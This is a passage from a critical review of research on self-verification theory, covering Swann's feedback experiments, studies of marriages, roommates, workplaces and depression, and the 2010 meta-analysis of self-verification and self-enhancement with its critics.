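The finding that everyone feels better after praise depends on self-reported mood. People may say that praise pleased them because they think it should have, or they may not notice that it made them uneasy. *Consistency over flattery* (Ayduk, Gyurak and colleagues, 2013) therefore looked at reactions that are harder to control.

They ran much the same procedure with 82 students at Berkeley and 69 at Harvard, four of whom they later excluded. In a mock job interview, each student gave a five-minute speech to two interviewers and then answered their questions for five minutes. The interviewers were acting, and thirty seconds into the speech they began either to smile and nod or to frown and shake their heads. A minute later they interrupted to say, for instance, that the student was very clear, or that she could be much clearer and more articulate.

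As in the 1987 experiment, students reported feeling worse after criticism whatever their self-esteem. But among students who had heard criticism, blood pressure during the question period rose more in those with higher self-esteem. In students with low self-esteem, it tended to rise more after praise than after criticism, though this difference fell short of statistical significance. At Berkeley, two coders watched the videotapes without sound and rated how unhappy the students looked. Students with high self-esteem looked unhappier when the interviewers criticised them, while the feedback made no reliable difference for those with low self-esteem.

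Ayduk and colleagues found that the effect of feedback depended on self-esteem, but most of that difference came from people with high self-esteem reacting badly to criticism. They also warned that blood pressure reflects how a person appraises a situation as well as how she feels about it. The measurements therefore do not support a statement as strong as Ashokkumar and Swann's later one, that praise left people with negative self-views feeling "threatened" and criticism left them "galvanized".

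"Low" self-esteem was again relative. Ayduk and colleagues illustrate their results with people one standard deviation below the average, a common way to represent low scorers. On their scale from 1 to 6, such a person would have scored about 4.3 at Berkeley and 3.9 at Harvard, both above the midpoint of 3.5. Swann complained in 1987 that researchers kept mistaking moderately confident students for people with negative self-views, and by his standard few of these students would have counted as having negative self-views.

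The Harvard students then did an unrelated task so the researchers could see whether the feedback affected later behaviour. They had ten minutes to make a collage from glue, glitter and 54 pieces of felt and paper, and six professional artists judged the results. Students with low self-esteem made more creative collages after criticism than after praise. Those with high self-esteem showed the opposite tendency, but not reliably. Ayduk and colleagues suggest that disconfirming feedback takes effort to deal with, which leaves less for the next task. They did not measure effort, and only 68 students made a collage, so the explanation remains a guess. If it is right, praise that a person can't believe could make her worse at an unrelated task.

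### Partners who undo the feedback

In all these experiments, people dealt with the feedback alone. Swann and Predmore (1985) studied couples who had been together for an average of 18 months to see what happens when people hear something surprising about themselves and then talk to someone who knows them.

One member of each couple described the other. These descriptions correlated moderately (.41) with the other person's self-view, so the researchers could compare couples with more and less agreement. The person described took a sham personality test and then joined either the partner or a stranger in another room. The experimenter came in, announced test results that contradicted the person's self-view, and left the two together for five minutes before measuring the self-view again.

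Swann reports that talking to a stranger did not protect people from the effect of the feedback. Partners who shared the person's self-view gave the most protection, and partners who agreed less gave some. They reduced the effect of favorable feedback on people with low self-esteem about as much as they reduced the effect of unfavorable feedback on people with high self-esteem. Swann calls such partners "accomplices", but they need not have meant any harm. A man who has thought of his girlfriend as shy for a year and a half will naturally express surprise if she scores as outgoing on a test.

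Couples already differed in agreement when they arrived, so it is hard to know how much of the protection came from agreement itself. Partners who know each other well may also be closer, and people may listen more to someone they feel close to.

This result was central to Swann's 1997 explanation of why self-views are so hard to change. He described a woman who learns in therapy to take pride in her strengths, then goes home to a husband who holds her in contempt. Her therapist may have persuaded her, but sees her far less often than her husband does. If her new self-view survives at home, her husband may press her to return to her former self or quit therapy. Swann therefore held that a person's relationships partly sustain their self-view.

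He thought that therapists have an advantage over spouses because they can agree that a person has failings and remain friendly, whereas a husband may feel that his wife's failings reflect on him and reject her for them. Finn and Tonsager (1992) tried something like this with people who were waiting for therapy. They established a warm relationship with each person and then gave feedback that confirmed the person's self-view, even when that meant saying that the person was depressed or angry. Two weeks later, these people had higher self-esteem and fewer psychological difficulties than a group that received no feedback.

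The researchers had apparently improved people's general opinion of themselves by confirming a bad self-view. Swann suggests that the patients gained confidence in how well they knew themselves and felt less alone because someone had made the effort to understand them. But the comparison can't show that confirmation was responsible, because the other group had received no feedback. An equally attentive but more flattering report from a kind therapist might have done as much good.

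### Pushing people further than they want to go

Swann, Pelham and Chidester (1988) tried to change people's beliefs about the roles of men and women by using their resistance to contrary feedback. They asked leading questions that presupposed a position slightly more extreme than the participant's own. For example, they asked conservatives, "Why do you think men always make better bosses than women?"

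The proposed explanation is that even a firmly conservative participant usually stops short of the most extreme position. When a question implies that she holds that position, she corrects it by mentioning some point on which she is more liberal. Having heard herself say this, she concludes that she must be more liberal than she had thought, and her position shifts in that direction.

Participants who were certain of their beliefs resisted the questions, and their beliefs then shifted in the opposite direction. Those who were uncertain hardly resisted, and their beliefs moved the way the questions pushed them. Swann adds that a follow-up study found the same result and ruled out the possibility that people had only changed their idea of what counts as conservative.

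Dislike of being pushed, which psychologists call reactance, doesn't explain the results on its own, because the uncertain participants heard the same sort of questions and did not resist. Swann treats reactance as a special case of self-verification in which the threatened self-view is the person's belief that she makes up her own mind. This conveniently absorbs a rival explanation, but it makes the theory harder to test.

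Opinions about bosses also differ from opinions about oneself. Swann links the experiment to a technique in which a therapist describes an unassertive client as a complete doormat, hoping she will protest and so behave more assertively. The 1988 results suggest caution, because a client who is sure she is only a little unassertive may well protest, but one who is unsure how unassertive she is may believe the therapist.

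### Praise that people can believe

Many self-help books tell people who think badly of themselves to repeat something flattering until they believe it. *Positive Self-Statements* (Joanne Wood, Elaine Perunovic and John Lee, 2009) tested this advice by having students repeat the sentence "I am a lovable person". Among students with low self-esteem, those who repeated it felt worse than those who didn't, while students with high self-esteem felt slightly better after repeating it. In a further experiment, students with low self-esteem felt better when they could consider how the sentence was both true and untrue than when they had to focus on how true it was. Wood and her colleagues suggested that the sentence was so far from what these students believed that repeating it reminded them of reasons to disagree.

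The explanation fits self-verification theory well, but the finding is uncertain because Flynn and Bordieri reported in 2020 that they had failed to replicate it. The original work is therefore poor grounds for warning people with low self-esteem that such sentences will harm them, though it also gives no reason to expect much benefit.

A compliment from a partner has the advantage that someone else believes it. Marigold, Holmes and Ross (2007) asked people to recall a compliment from a romantic partner and write about why the partner admired them. Ashokkumar and Swann report that people with low self-esteem who did this felt happier and thought better of themselves and the relationship. In experiments published in 2010, the same exercise made them less likely to behave badly when something threatened the relationship.

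The wording of the instruction seems to matter. A woman who explains why her partner admires her has already accepted that he does, and she can then treat the compliment as a sign of a lasting opinion rather than a passing remark. Zunick, Fazio and Vasey (2015) used a similar approach with achievements, asking people to recall a past success, such as a speech that went well, and write about why they had succeeded. Participants with negative self-views then rated their ability more highly and kept trying after a later failure.

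Thinking about a compliment in general terms can also do harm. Kille and colleagues (2017) found that people with low self-esteem enjoyed a compliment as much as anyone else if they thought about it concretely, as a remark about a particular thing they had done. When they thought about its broader meaning, they noticed that it conflicted with their opinion of themselves. For example, a woman whose husband says she was thoughtful to ring his mother can agree that she made the call without deciding whether she is a thoughtful person.

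This seems to contradict Marigold and colleagues, who got good results by leading people towards a general conclusion. Ashokkumar and Swann reconcile the two findings by saying that an exercise must direct people towards a favourable generalisation rather than leave them to compare the compliment with their self-view. This is plausible, but they come close to saying that broad reflection helps when people reach a pleasant conclusion. A therapist would want to know in advance which instructions will lead a particular client to such a conclusion.

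Kille's results and the 1988 experiment suggest that feedback moves people more easily when it begins near what they already believe. The wife in the example accepts a small claim about a telephone call, and a question only slightly beyond her own position provokes the conservative participant. Neither experiment varied the distance step by step, so we don't know how far feedback can be from a self-view before people reject it.

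### How long the changes last

In most of these experiments, the researchers measured the change within minutes. Swann and Predmore waited five minutes after delivering the feedback, and the participants in *The Cognitive-Affective Crossfire* reported their mood before they left. The effects that Marigold and colleagues produced were still present after two weeks, as was the improvement in the people Finn and Tonsager studied. Neither Swann's articles nor his chapter with Ashokkumar reports a change from any of these methods over a longer period.

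Swann distinguishes self-conceptions from self-images to explain why laboratory changes may not last. A self-conception is a general belief about oneself built up over years, which he compares to a composite of all the frames in a film. A self-image concerns one moment or situation, like a single frame. A student who reads that she seemed confident during a speech may think of herself as confident for the rest of the afternoon without revising her belief that she is shy. A questionnaire given right after the feedback would record a change whether or not she had revised that belief.

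A student who keeps thinking about the evaluation might revise the general belief as well. *I Think, Therefore I Change* (2025) presents reflection as a cause of self-concept change after contrary feedback. Swann's experiments with hurried and distracted people suggest that reflection can also lead people to reject praise. The outcome may depend on whether people look for reasons the praise is true or check it against what they already believe.

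Swann thinks lasting change requires a change in how family and friends treat the person. None of the exercises with compliments tried to bring that about, though Marigold and colleagues did begin with something a partner had said. Ashokkumar and Swann admit that, decades after Swann first proposed the theory, psychologists still know very little about how to raise self-esteem permanently.

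## Evidence from marriages, roommates and depressed patients

Swann thinks that family and friends help to keep a negative self-view in place. If so, people who think badly of themselves should tend to stay with others who agree. Experiments in which people choose between strangers can't test this, so researchers have asked people about the spouses, roommates and employers they already had. These relationships matter more to the people in them, but researchers can't assign spouses at random, so the results have more possible explanations than those of the experiments.

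### Commitment to a critical spouse

Swann, Hixon and De La Ronde (1992), in *Embracing the Bitter "Truth"*, found that married people with positive self-views reported more commitment to spouses who thought well of them, while those with negative self-views reported more commitment to spouses who thought poorly of them. The study compared people who had different spouses, and no one in it chose between two.

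In 1994 Swann, De La Ronde and Hixon compared married couples with dating couples. Married people felt closest to spouses who saw them as they saw themselves, even when that view was negative. Dating people felt closest to partners who thought well of them, regardless of how they saw themselves.

Ashokkumar and Swann suggest that people who are dating mainly want to keep the relationship alive, and begin to want confirmation of their self-views only once they are confident that the partner is "hooked". In his 2005 review, Swann offers a different explanation, that an opinion troubles people only when it comes from someone who ought to know. A woman can put a new boyfriend's excessive admiration down to ignorance, but not her husband's after ten years. Marriage usually brings both security and familiarity, so we can't tell which matters by comparing married with dating couples. Couples who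 had dated for a long time without feeling secure would help to separate the two explanations, since the first predicts that they would still prefer praise and the second that they would want confirmation.

The dating and married couples were also different people. If dating couples who disagree about each other tend to separate before marrying, married couples could differ from dating ones even if nobody's preferences changed.

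Other researchers have found similar results in marriage. Swann lists six studies, only two of which he co-wrote, in which people felt less close to, or less satisfied with, spouses who saw them more or less favourably than they saw themselves. Cast and Burke (2002) found that spouses in such marriages were also more inclined to separate or divorce. A confident man whose wife looks down on him has good reason to be unhappy whether or not the theory is right, so the more important evidence comes from people with low self-views and admiring spouses. Ashokkumar and Swann report that these people were also less committed and were especially likely to divorce.

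### The case for a partner who idealises

Murray, Holmes and Griffin (1996), in *The Benefits of Positive Illusions*, expected people to be happiest with partners who thought more highly of them than they thought of themselves. They recruited 98 dating couples, who were 19.5 years old on average and had been together for 19 months. They also recruited 82 older couples, mostly at a science museum in Toronto. These couples had been together for an average of six and a half years, and the researchers called them married, although 11 were engaged and 11 were living together.

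Each person rated themselves, their partner, an ideal partner and a typical partner from 1 to 9 on 21 qualities, such as patience, moodiness and wit. Three more questions measured satisfaction with the relationship. On average, married people rated their partners at 6.51, while the partners rated themselves at 6.24. The dating couples' averages were 6.70 and 6.30, though the men rated their girlfriends no higher than the women rated themselves.

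Murray and colleagues then estimated how satisfaction varied with a partner's opinion when a person's own self-rating stayed the same. In both groups, people were more satisfied when their partners saw more good in them than they saw in themselves. The coefficients were .20 for married couples and .24 for dating couples. This means that when a partner's opinion was one standard deviation higher (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average), satisfaction was about a fifth to a quarter of a standard deviation higher. Satisfaction was more strongly linked to how much people idealised their own partners, with coefficients of .34 for married couples and .53 for dating couples.

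These averages could still hide a minority who wanted criticism, so Murray and colleagues also tested self-verification directly. They calculated how far each person's self-rating was from the average self-rating and how far the partner's rating of that person was from the average partner rating, then multiplied the two numbers. The product is positive when both ratings are above average or both are below, and negative when one is above and the other below. If people want partners to share their self-views, their satisfaction should rise with this product, even after accounting for how highly their partners rate them.

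Among married people, the product had no detectable effect on how satisfied they were with their spouse's view of them. Among dating women, it seemed to have the opposite effect to the one the theory predicts, but this effect disappeared when the researchers removed one extremely dissatisfied woman from the analysis. The researchers also divided people into groups with low, medium and high self-esteem, and in every group people tended to be happier when their partners thought more highly of them.

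Married men were least satisfied when their wives had relatively low opinions of themselves and the husbands shared those opinions. This is less relevant to self-verification theory than it seems, because the finding concerns the husbands' happiness and the theory is about how the wives feel. A man may be unhappy with a wife he thinks little of whether or not she agrees with him.

A more serious difficulty is that these couples included few people with negative self-views, which makes it hard to test what such people want. Married people's average self-rating was about 6.2, with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 0.8, so someone one standard deviation below the average would still have scored about 5.5, above the scale's midpoint of 5. Average satisfaction was about 8 out of 9, so there can't have been many miserable marriages either. Murray and colleagues show that moderately confident people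 in mostly happy relationships benefit from a generous partner, or at least that generosity and happiness go together, but their findings are much less informative about people who are convinced they are unlovable.

They also point out that, because they questioned each couple only once, happiness may be a cause of idealising a partner as well as a result. Similarly, in Swann's studies, commitment to a marriage could change how someone sees a spouse.

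### Loved overall and known in detail

A man can think his wife is a wonderful person and a terrible driver. If she also thinks she drives badly, his opinion confirms that specific self-view while still praising her as a whole. Neff, Karney and colleagues (2009), in *Self-Evaluation Motives in Close Relationships*, call this combination "global enhancement and specific verification". On this account, researchers who argue that people want praise would be right about global opinions, and those who argue that people want their self-views confirmed would be right about specific ones.

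Differences between the questionnaires make this plausible. Swann and colleagues asked about qualities such as looks, musical talent and athletic ability. A husband can rate his wife low on all of these and still adore her. Murray and colleagues asked mostly about how someone treats other people, such as whether they are affectionate, thoughtless or responsive to their partner's needs. A husband who rates his wife poorly on these qualities comes close to calling her a bad wife, and few people would find that reassuring, even if they agreed.

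Murray and colleagues suggested something similar themselves. In their example, a woman who knows from school gym classes that she is clumsy gets little pleasure when her husband praises her athletic skill, and may think less of his judgement. If she also worries that her shyness makes her seem cold, she might be comforted when he calls her warm. Praise about warmth is easier to believe because there is no agreed way to measure it.

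Their own results only partly support this. When they looked only at the more public qualities on their list, such as intelligence and wit, they still found no sign of self-verification in marriage. They also gave 56 of the dating participants the questionnaire Swann and his colleagues had used, and again people were happier with partners who idealised them. This second result does little to resolve the disagreement, because Swann had also found that dating people prefer praise.

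Another of their analyses is directly relevant to specific verification. For each couple, they calculated how closely the partner's ranking of a person's qualities matched the person's own, such as whether both considered her more patient than witty. This measure ignores how favourable the ratings were overall. Married couples agreed moderately well, with an average correlation of about .4, but those who agreed more were no happier. If people simply enjoyed having a spouse who knew their particular strengths and weaknesses, agreement should have shown some link with happiness.

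Perhaps being known keeps people in a marriage without making them happier. Swann, Hixon and De La Ronde measured commitment, and people can be committed to a spouse who doesn't make them happy. Similarly, people in the laboratory experiments trusted a critic's judgement but felt worse after hearing it. But Swann says several later marriage studies measured satisfaction too, so the choice of measure can't explain the whole disagreement.

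Lackenbauer and colleagues note that people want charitable partners and also say they want honest ones. Neff and Karney's distinction explains how one person can want both, but accepting it means giving up part of Swann's theory, which holds that people want others to confirm their view of their overall worth as well as of particular traits. This compromise is hardest to apply to people who think they are completely worthless.

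### Other reasons to stay with a critic

People with low self-views may have fewer partners to choose from, or believe that they do. A man who expects other women to reject him may stay with a wife who belittles him. That expectation alone would make him equally committed to a kind wife. But a wife who keeps telling him he is dull also gives him a reason to think everyone else would find him dull. He could therefore become more committed to her than he would be to a wife who admired him, even if he had no wish to hear her opinion.

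The same difficulty arises with evidence about abuse. Swann cites a 1995 conference paper he wrote with Buckner on women who marry hostile, egotistical and dictatorial men. Women with low self-esteem seemed particularly likely to do so, and women involved with such men were especially likely to report physical abuse. Swann presents this as a danger of choosing partners who confirm a negative self-view. But living with a violent husband could also lower a woman's self-esteem, and it could make leaving dangerous. To tell which came first, researchers would need to have measured the women's self-esteem before they met their husbands.

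People with low self-views may also marry one another and feel at ease because they have so much in common, in which case their low opinions of each other may matter little. Murray and colleagues found very little resemblance between spouses' overall self-ratings, which had a correlation of .05. Among dating couples, the correlation was .24. Spouses could still share a religion, a background or a sense of humour, which self-ratings would not capture.

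The third alternative is that the critical spouse is right. Murray and colleagues used people's self-ratings as a stand-in for the truth, because there is no better standard for something like warmth. They described a wife who agreed with her husband's self-rating as understanding him. Swann would say that she verified his self-view, and the same two ratings fit either description. If the husband is disorganised, a wife who knows it won't leave him in charge of the passports, and their holidays will go better. He may value that without caring whether she confirms what he thinks of himself.

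This is close to Swann's pragmatic reason for self-verification, and the two explanations make different predictions only when a self-view is false. To identify false self-views, researchers would need an outside measure of the quality, such as a test or ratings by people who know neither spouse's opinion. They could then ask whether a competent man who thinks he is incompetent is more committed to a wife who shares his mistake.

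### Roommates and study groups

Studies of roommates avoid some of the problems with studies of marriages. Students often have little say in whom they first live with, and moving out is much easier than getting divorced. In 2002 Swann and Pelham reported that students with firmly held self-views planned to find a new roommate when the current one saw them either more or less favourably than they saw themselves. A shortage of alternatives would not explain why a student plans to leave someone who likes her. The finding also concerns students with firm self-views, which fits Swann's theory.

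Still, a student might want to leave a roommate who thinks too highly of him because of how the roommate behaves. For example, a roommate who thinks a shy student is very outgoing may keep inviting people over. The student might then plan to leave more because of the guests than because of his roommate's opinion of him.

McNulty and Swann (1994) followed students over a semester and found that roommates gradually came to see them as they saw themselves. Students' self-views also moved towards their roommates' first impressions, but less. Swann treats this as self-verification overcoming behavioural confirmation outside the laboratory. Some of the change in roommates' views may simply come from getting to know the students. A student who thinks she is untidy probably is, and after three months her roommate will have noticed without her trying to show it. If so, roommates' views would move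 most towards students' self-views on traits that are easy to see.

Swann, Milton and Polzer (2000) found the same pattern in study groups of business students. Halfway through the semester, they measured how far each student had brought the others to see them as they saw themselves. Students who had done so felt more connected to their groups by the end, and the researchers also found better performance on creative tasks, such as planning how to market a new product. This held for negative self-views as well as positive ones. Swann suggests that people who feel understood are more willing to risk an unusual idea. Knowing who is bad at arithmetic would also help a group, because it could give that work to someone else.

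### Pay and fair treatment at work

Employers express their opinion of an employee partly through pay. Schroeder, Josephs and Swann (2004) examined whether people with low self-esteem would leave jobs in which their pay was rising. They measured the self-esteem of 7,758 college students and obtained records of the students' earnings with each employer between 1994 and 1999.

For the first two years, the combination of self-esteem and pay made no difference to how long people stayed in their jobs. After that, people with high self-esteem were more likely to stay if their wages rose, while those with low self-esteem tended to leave if they got raises and stay if they didn't. Swann compares this to the difference between dating and marriage. A new employer who pays too much may not yet know the employee well, but should after two years.

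The size of the sample and the use of actual earnings make this one of the more striking results in favour of the theory. A shortage of other jobs could explain why people with low self-esteem stay without a raise, but not why they leave after getting one. They may instead have been worse at their jobs, and left because the work overwhelmed them or because their employer dismissed them. The pattern remained when the researchers controlled for how able the participants thought they were. However, self-rated ability is a doubtful substitute for performance, especially among people who may rate themselves too low. Raises can also come with longer hours or responsibility for other people, and someone who lacks confidence might object to the responsibility rather than the money.

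Wiesenfeld, Swann and colleagues (2007) studied whether employees thought their organisation made decisions fairly, rather than how much it paid them. Fair procedures imply that an employee deserves consideration, so they should be uncomfortable for someone convinced that she doesn't. According to UT Austin's *Work of Psychologist Featured in Washington Post* (2007), a news item from Swann's university, people with high self-esteem preferred to work for companies that treated them fairly. People with low self-esteem felt no more committed to fairer organisations, and "if anything" their commitment rose as fairness fell.

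The words "if anything" matter because indifference to fairness has many possible causes. An employee who doubts that she could find another job may stay loyal however her manager behaves, and one who expects to lose every dispute may not care how the company settles them. Only a real preference for unfair treatment would clearly favour self-verification. Ashokkumar and Swann reasonably cite the study as evidence that people with negative self-views tolerate exploitative employers, but tolerating such an employer does not show that they want to be treated badly.

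### Depression

Swann opens his 1997 article with a patient, Ms W, whom Widiger had described in 1988. She had a history of abuse and wrongly believed that her partner, Mr S, was unfaithful. She looked for proof and resisted evidence to the contrary. The better he treated her, the more depressed and pessimistic she became. Widiger thought she had accepted the abuse as a fair measure of her worth, so she felt threatened by a caring partner. She may equally have been afraid of losing the first person who was kind to her. Either would make kindness frightening, and a single case can't show which explanation is right.

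Swann, Wenzlaff, Krull and Pelham (1992) found the same tendency in depressed students, who were more inclined than others to prefer people who thought poorly of them. As noted earlier, these students also asked their roommates for negative evaluations and were later rejected. Clinical psychologists call asking for such evaluations negative feedback seeking.

Two comments in the same journal, by Hooley and Richters and by Alloy and Lipman, questioned whether a desire for self-verification was responsible. Depressed people might instead lack the usual preference for praise, and so choose more criticism than other people without being drawn to it. Or they might choose a critic because a gloomy opinion seems more natural to someone in a gloomy mood.

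Swann, Wenzlaff and Tafarodi replied with the study in which participants could avoid both evaluators by joining a different experiment. People still chose the critic, which counts against the explanation that they were merely indifferent to praise, since indifference would give them no reason to prefer a critic to an unrelated task. The study does less to rule out an effect of mood, because a depressed person's mood and self-view usually worsen together and the experimenters did not change one without the other.

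In their 1996 study, Giesler, Josephs and Swann went beyond students with mild symptoms by including people with clinical depression. They also separated depression from low self-esteem. Participants chose between favourable and unfavourable feedback about themselves.

| Group | Chose unfavourable feedback |
|---|---|
| Depressed | 82% |
| Low self-esteem, not depressed | 64% |
| High self-esteem | 25% |

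Among depressed people, 82 per cent chose the unfavourable feedback, well above the roughly half expected if they had no preference. The result for the middle group, people with low self-esteem, is less impressive, since more than a third of them preferred favourable feedback.

Swann attributes the gap between the first two groups to certainty, since depressed people are "presumably" thoroughly convinced that they are worthless. His theory predicts this gap, but depression differs from low self-esteem in many other ways. For instance, it often brings guilt, and people who feel guilty may think they ought to hear the worst. A stronger test would compare depressed people who are equally ill but differ in how sure they are of their faults.

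Thomas Joiner reported in 1995 that students who wanted negative feedback, and whose roommates did think badly of them, were at greater risk of becoming more depressed over the following weeks. Wanting criticism seemed to do harm mainly when the roommate had a low opinion of the student. If so, a depressed student's choice of roommate could affect the course of her illness, and a clinician would have reason to ask what she wants to hear from the people she lives with as well as how they treat her.

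## The meta-analysis and the dispute over what it shows

By 2010 psychologists had published enough studies for either side to cite a dozen in its favour. Yet several prominent reviewers had relied on a single 1993 article by Constantine Sedikides as proof that self-enhancement is the stronger motive. In *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy?*, Kwang and Swann (2010) instead carried out a meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies. Tracy Kwang worked with Swann at Austin, so the meta-analysis came from one side of the dispute.

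### Which studies counted

Both theories predict that a confident person will prefer praise. Kwang and Swann therefore included a study only if the researchers measured participants' self-views, recruited people with negative as well as positive ones, and compared favourable with unfavourable evaluations. The evaluation also had to concern the same quality as the self-view. They excluded a study that measured how socially skilled people thought they were and then gave them results on a spatial task, because someone who thinks she is socially awkward may not think she has poor spatial ability, in which case a bad result would not confirm her self-view.

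The meta-analysis used two scores for each study. The self-enhancement score measures how far participants as a whole favoured positive evaluations. The self-verification score measures how much more people with positive self-views favoured positive evaluations than people with negative self-views did.

This means a study can count as evidence of self-verification even if nobody in it preferred criticism. In a 2004 study by Silvera and Seger, for example, the self-enhancement score was .90, close to the maximum, and the self-verification score was .18. Nearly everyone wanted praise, and people with negative self-views wanted it slightly less. Kwang and Swann defend the scoring by arguing that the theory is about how well an evaluation fits a person's self-view, and that even praise can be too strong to fit. But this scoring is a much weaker test than checking whether people with negative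 self-views choose the critic.

### What the averages show

Kwang and Swann expressed each result as a correlation (*r*), an effect size that shows how strongly two things are related. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship. The table gives their average correlations after exclusions.

| Kind of response | Studies | Participants | Self-enhancement | Self-verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
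| Judgements, such as how accurate the feedback is | 38 | 3,974 | .18 | .30 |
| Emotional reactions | 25 | 4,112 | .29 | .13 |
| Feedback seeking | 19 | 1,624 | .22 | .25 |
| Relationship quality, high risk of rejection | 10 | 1,529 | .31 | .08 |
| Relationship quality, low risk of rejection | 5 | 862 | .05 | .19 |

The feedback-seeking studies suggest that a negative self-view typically cancels the usual preference for praise without replacing it with a preference for criticism. If participants had split evenly between praise and criticism overall, a self-verification effect of .25 would mean that about 62 of every 100 people with positive self-views chose praise, compared with about 38 of every 100 with negative self-views. But participants leaned towards praise, and the self-enhancement effect of .22 raises both figures by about 11, to roughly three-quarters and one-half. These figures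 are approximate, partly because some studies asked for ratings rather than choices.

The averages for judgements and emotions agree with the 1987 experiment, in which students with negative self-views believed their critics but felt worse. The result for feedback seeking also depended on how it was measured. Self-verification was stronger when participants had to choose which feedback to see (.32 against .18), but self-enhancement was stronger when they rated how much they would like to see each kind (.41 against .27).

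Kwang and Swann also wanted to compare how people behave towards someone who misjudges them, but only one study qualified, the 1982 game in which a partner called participants dominant or submissive. They sensibly drew no conclusion from the 24 people it contributed.

They did conclude that self-verification was significantly stronger than self-enhancement in feedback seeking, but the statistics behind this conclusion are doubtful. They treated the 1,624 participants as though each had supplied a separate comparison of the two motives, when there were only 19 comparisons, one for each study. If we use the number of studies instead, the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from about .15 in favour of self-verification to about .09 in favour of self-enhancement. The same correction removes self-verification's clear lead in judgements, but the differences for emotions and for both kinds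 of relationship remain.

Defenders of self-enhancement could reply that feelings are the best guide to what people really want, and the evidence on feelings clearly favors self-enhancement. Kwang and Swann see no reason to trust feelings over choices. They add that people may enjoy praise because it usually leads to something else they want, such as a job or a friend. This is possible, but one could equally say that people like confirmation only for what it brings, and Swann comes close to saying so himself when he gives a pragmatic reason for self-verification.

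### When criticism may mean rejection

The last two rows of the table depend on the idea that a person can't keep getting confirmation from a partner who has rejected her and left. Kwang and Swann therefore expected people with negative self-views to welcome a critical partner only when his criticism did not suggest that he was about to leave.

Kwang and Swann took this idea partly from a 1999 experiment by Rudich and Vallacher, in which participants believed the unfavourable evaluator was likely to reject them. People with negative self-views favoured the admiring evaluator even more strongly than other people did. Kwang and Swann left this experiment out of their averages because it had mixed criticism with rejection, but used it to justify dividing the relationship studies by risk of rejection, which they classed as high in dating and low in marriage. They made an exception for marriage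 studies that asked about a spouse's overall worth, or about qualities such as warmth, since a husband who finds his wife cold may not want to stay.

The reasoning is sensible, but Kwang and Swann drew up the categories after they knew the results of the best-known studies. Murray and colleagues had found no sign of self-verification in married couples, and Kwang and Swann's rule places those couples in the category where the theory no longer predicts any. Like Neff and Karney's distinction between global and specific opinions, the rule also limits self-verification in marriage mainly to particular traits.

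The best evidence for the division comes from two studies by Neff and Karney (2005), which measured opinions about both specific traits and overall worth in the same couples. Agreement about specific traits was associated with a lower chance of divorce (.14 and .17), while agreement about overall worth was almost unrelated to it (.03 and −.06). But Neff and Karney's own account, which doesn't mention rejection, also predicts this pattern.

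The second study in Katz and Beach (2000) fits the explanation badly. It examined initial romantic attraction, when people have no commitment to rely on, yet its self-verification effect was .88, the largest in any of the relationship studies. Without this study, the average for high-risk relationships would fall from .08 to about −.04.

### Questions people ask themselves

In *Assessment, enhancement, and verification determinants of the self-evaluation process*, Sedikides (1993) compared self-enhancement and self-verification with a third motive, self-assessment. Participants chose questions to ask themselves when considering whether they had various traits. The questions differed in how well they revealed whether a person has the trait, and in how likely they were to produce the answer that she does. For example, a woman wondering whether she is kind could ask whether she gives up her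 evenings to help friends, or merely whether she has ever held a door open.

Participants chose more revealing questions about good traits than about bad ones when the traits were central to how they saw themselves. They also tended to confirm having the good traits more than the bad ones. Sedikides concluded that self-enhancement was the strongest of the three motives, followed by self-verification.

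Swann's participants had to deal with another person's or a computer's opinion of them, while those in Sedikides's study were alone with their thoughts. No one else was forming an opinion of Sedikides's participants, so his experiment could not test whether people want others to share their self-views. People may also find it easier to flatter themselves in private than to believe a stranger's flattery.

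Kwang and Swann mainly object that Sedikides measured participants' existing self-views in only one of his six experiments, and he acknowledged that an adequate test of self-verification would need to measure them. In that experiment, the effects were nearly equal, at .50 for self-enhancement and .46 for self-verification. Kwang and Swann extend the objection to dozens of other studies. About 70 per cent of people in an ordinary sample think well of themselves, so when participants prefer praise, most of them may be confirming what they already believe. This makes the studies ambiguous, but it doesn't make them evidence for self-verification.

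The article nevertheless remained influential. In *Self-Enhancement and Self-Protection Motivation*, Sedikides, Skowronski and Gaertner (2004) still ranked self-enhancement above both rival motives.

### Gregg's ugly duckling

Aiden Gregg, a colleague of Sedikides at the University of Southampton, made a more radical objection. In *Is Identity Per Se Irrelevant?* (2009), he accepted that people with negative self-views often seek criticism and that this can sustain those views, but he denied that they seek it because they want to keep those views.

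Gregg starts by distinguishing what people do from what they want. Someone might choose to spend a free afternoon on paperwork, for example, out of obligation rather than desire. He then argues that belief works in much the same way, because reason obliges people to accept some things they wish were false.

He illustrates this with a duckling who is convinced he is ugly and longs to be a swan. One duckling on the pond thinks he is beautiful, and another thinks he is ugly. Given his belief, he must think the admirer is wrong and the critic is right. If he wants information about himself, he has reason to talk only to the critic, so he chooses the critic, although he would be delighted to learn that the critic was wrong.

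According to Gregg, depressed people are in the same position. They choose criticism because they find it credible, and their choice can be explained without an extra desire to confirm an identity. He calls this "raison oblige" theory and argues that it also explains the conditions that seemed to favour Swann. On his account, hurried people choose the admirer because they have no time to judge whether the praise is true, while people who are certain of a negative self-view are surer that the praise is false.

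Gregg adds that if people with negative self-views wanted confirmation, criticism should upset them less than it upsets others, because it would satisfy one desire while frustrating another. In the 1987 experiment, it upset both groups about equally. He also doubts the study in which participants explained their choices aloud. The article gave three remarks to illustrate the comfort of having one's self-view confirmed. Gregg points out that only one mentions feeling at ease, while all three are about whether the evaluator was right.

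Gregg asked people separately whether they believed feedback about themselves and whether they wanted it to be true. In his first study, 179 participants imagined receiving flattering or critical remarks about their personality. Those with lower self-esteem found the criticism more believable, with a correlation of about .4. (Gregg reverses the direction in the sentence reporting this result, apparently by mistake, since he gives the direction described here in his summary.) But they were, if anything, less keen than others for the criticism to be true. In the second study, 141 high school students and parents imagined that someone had formed a flattering or critical opinion of their looks or intelligence. Whatever they thought of themselves, they wanted the flattering opinions to be right and the critical ones to be wrong.

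These results are weaker evidence against Swann's theory than they look. Gregg asked whether people wanted an opinion to be true, whereas Swann's theory is about whether they want others to hold it. A man who believes he is disorganised can wish that he weren't and still want his colleagues to know that he is, so that they don't put him in charge of the accounts. Participants' self-views also made no difference to how much they wanted to spend more time with Chris. This counts against Swann's prediction, but it also means Gregg's study did not reproduce the preference he was trying to explain.

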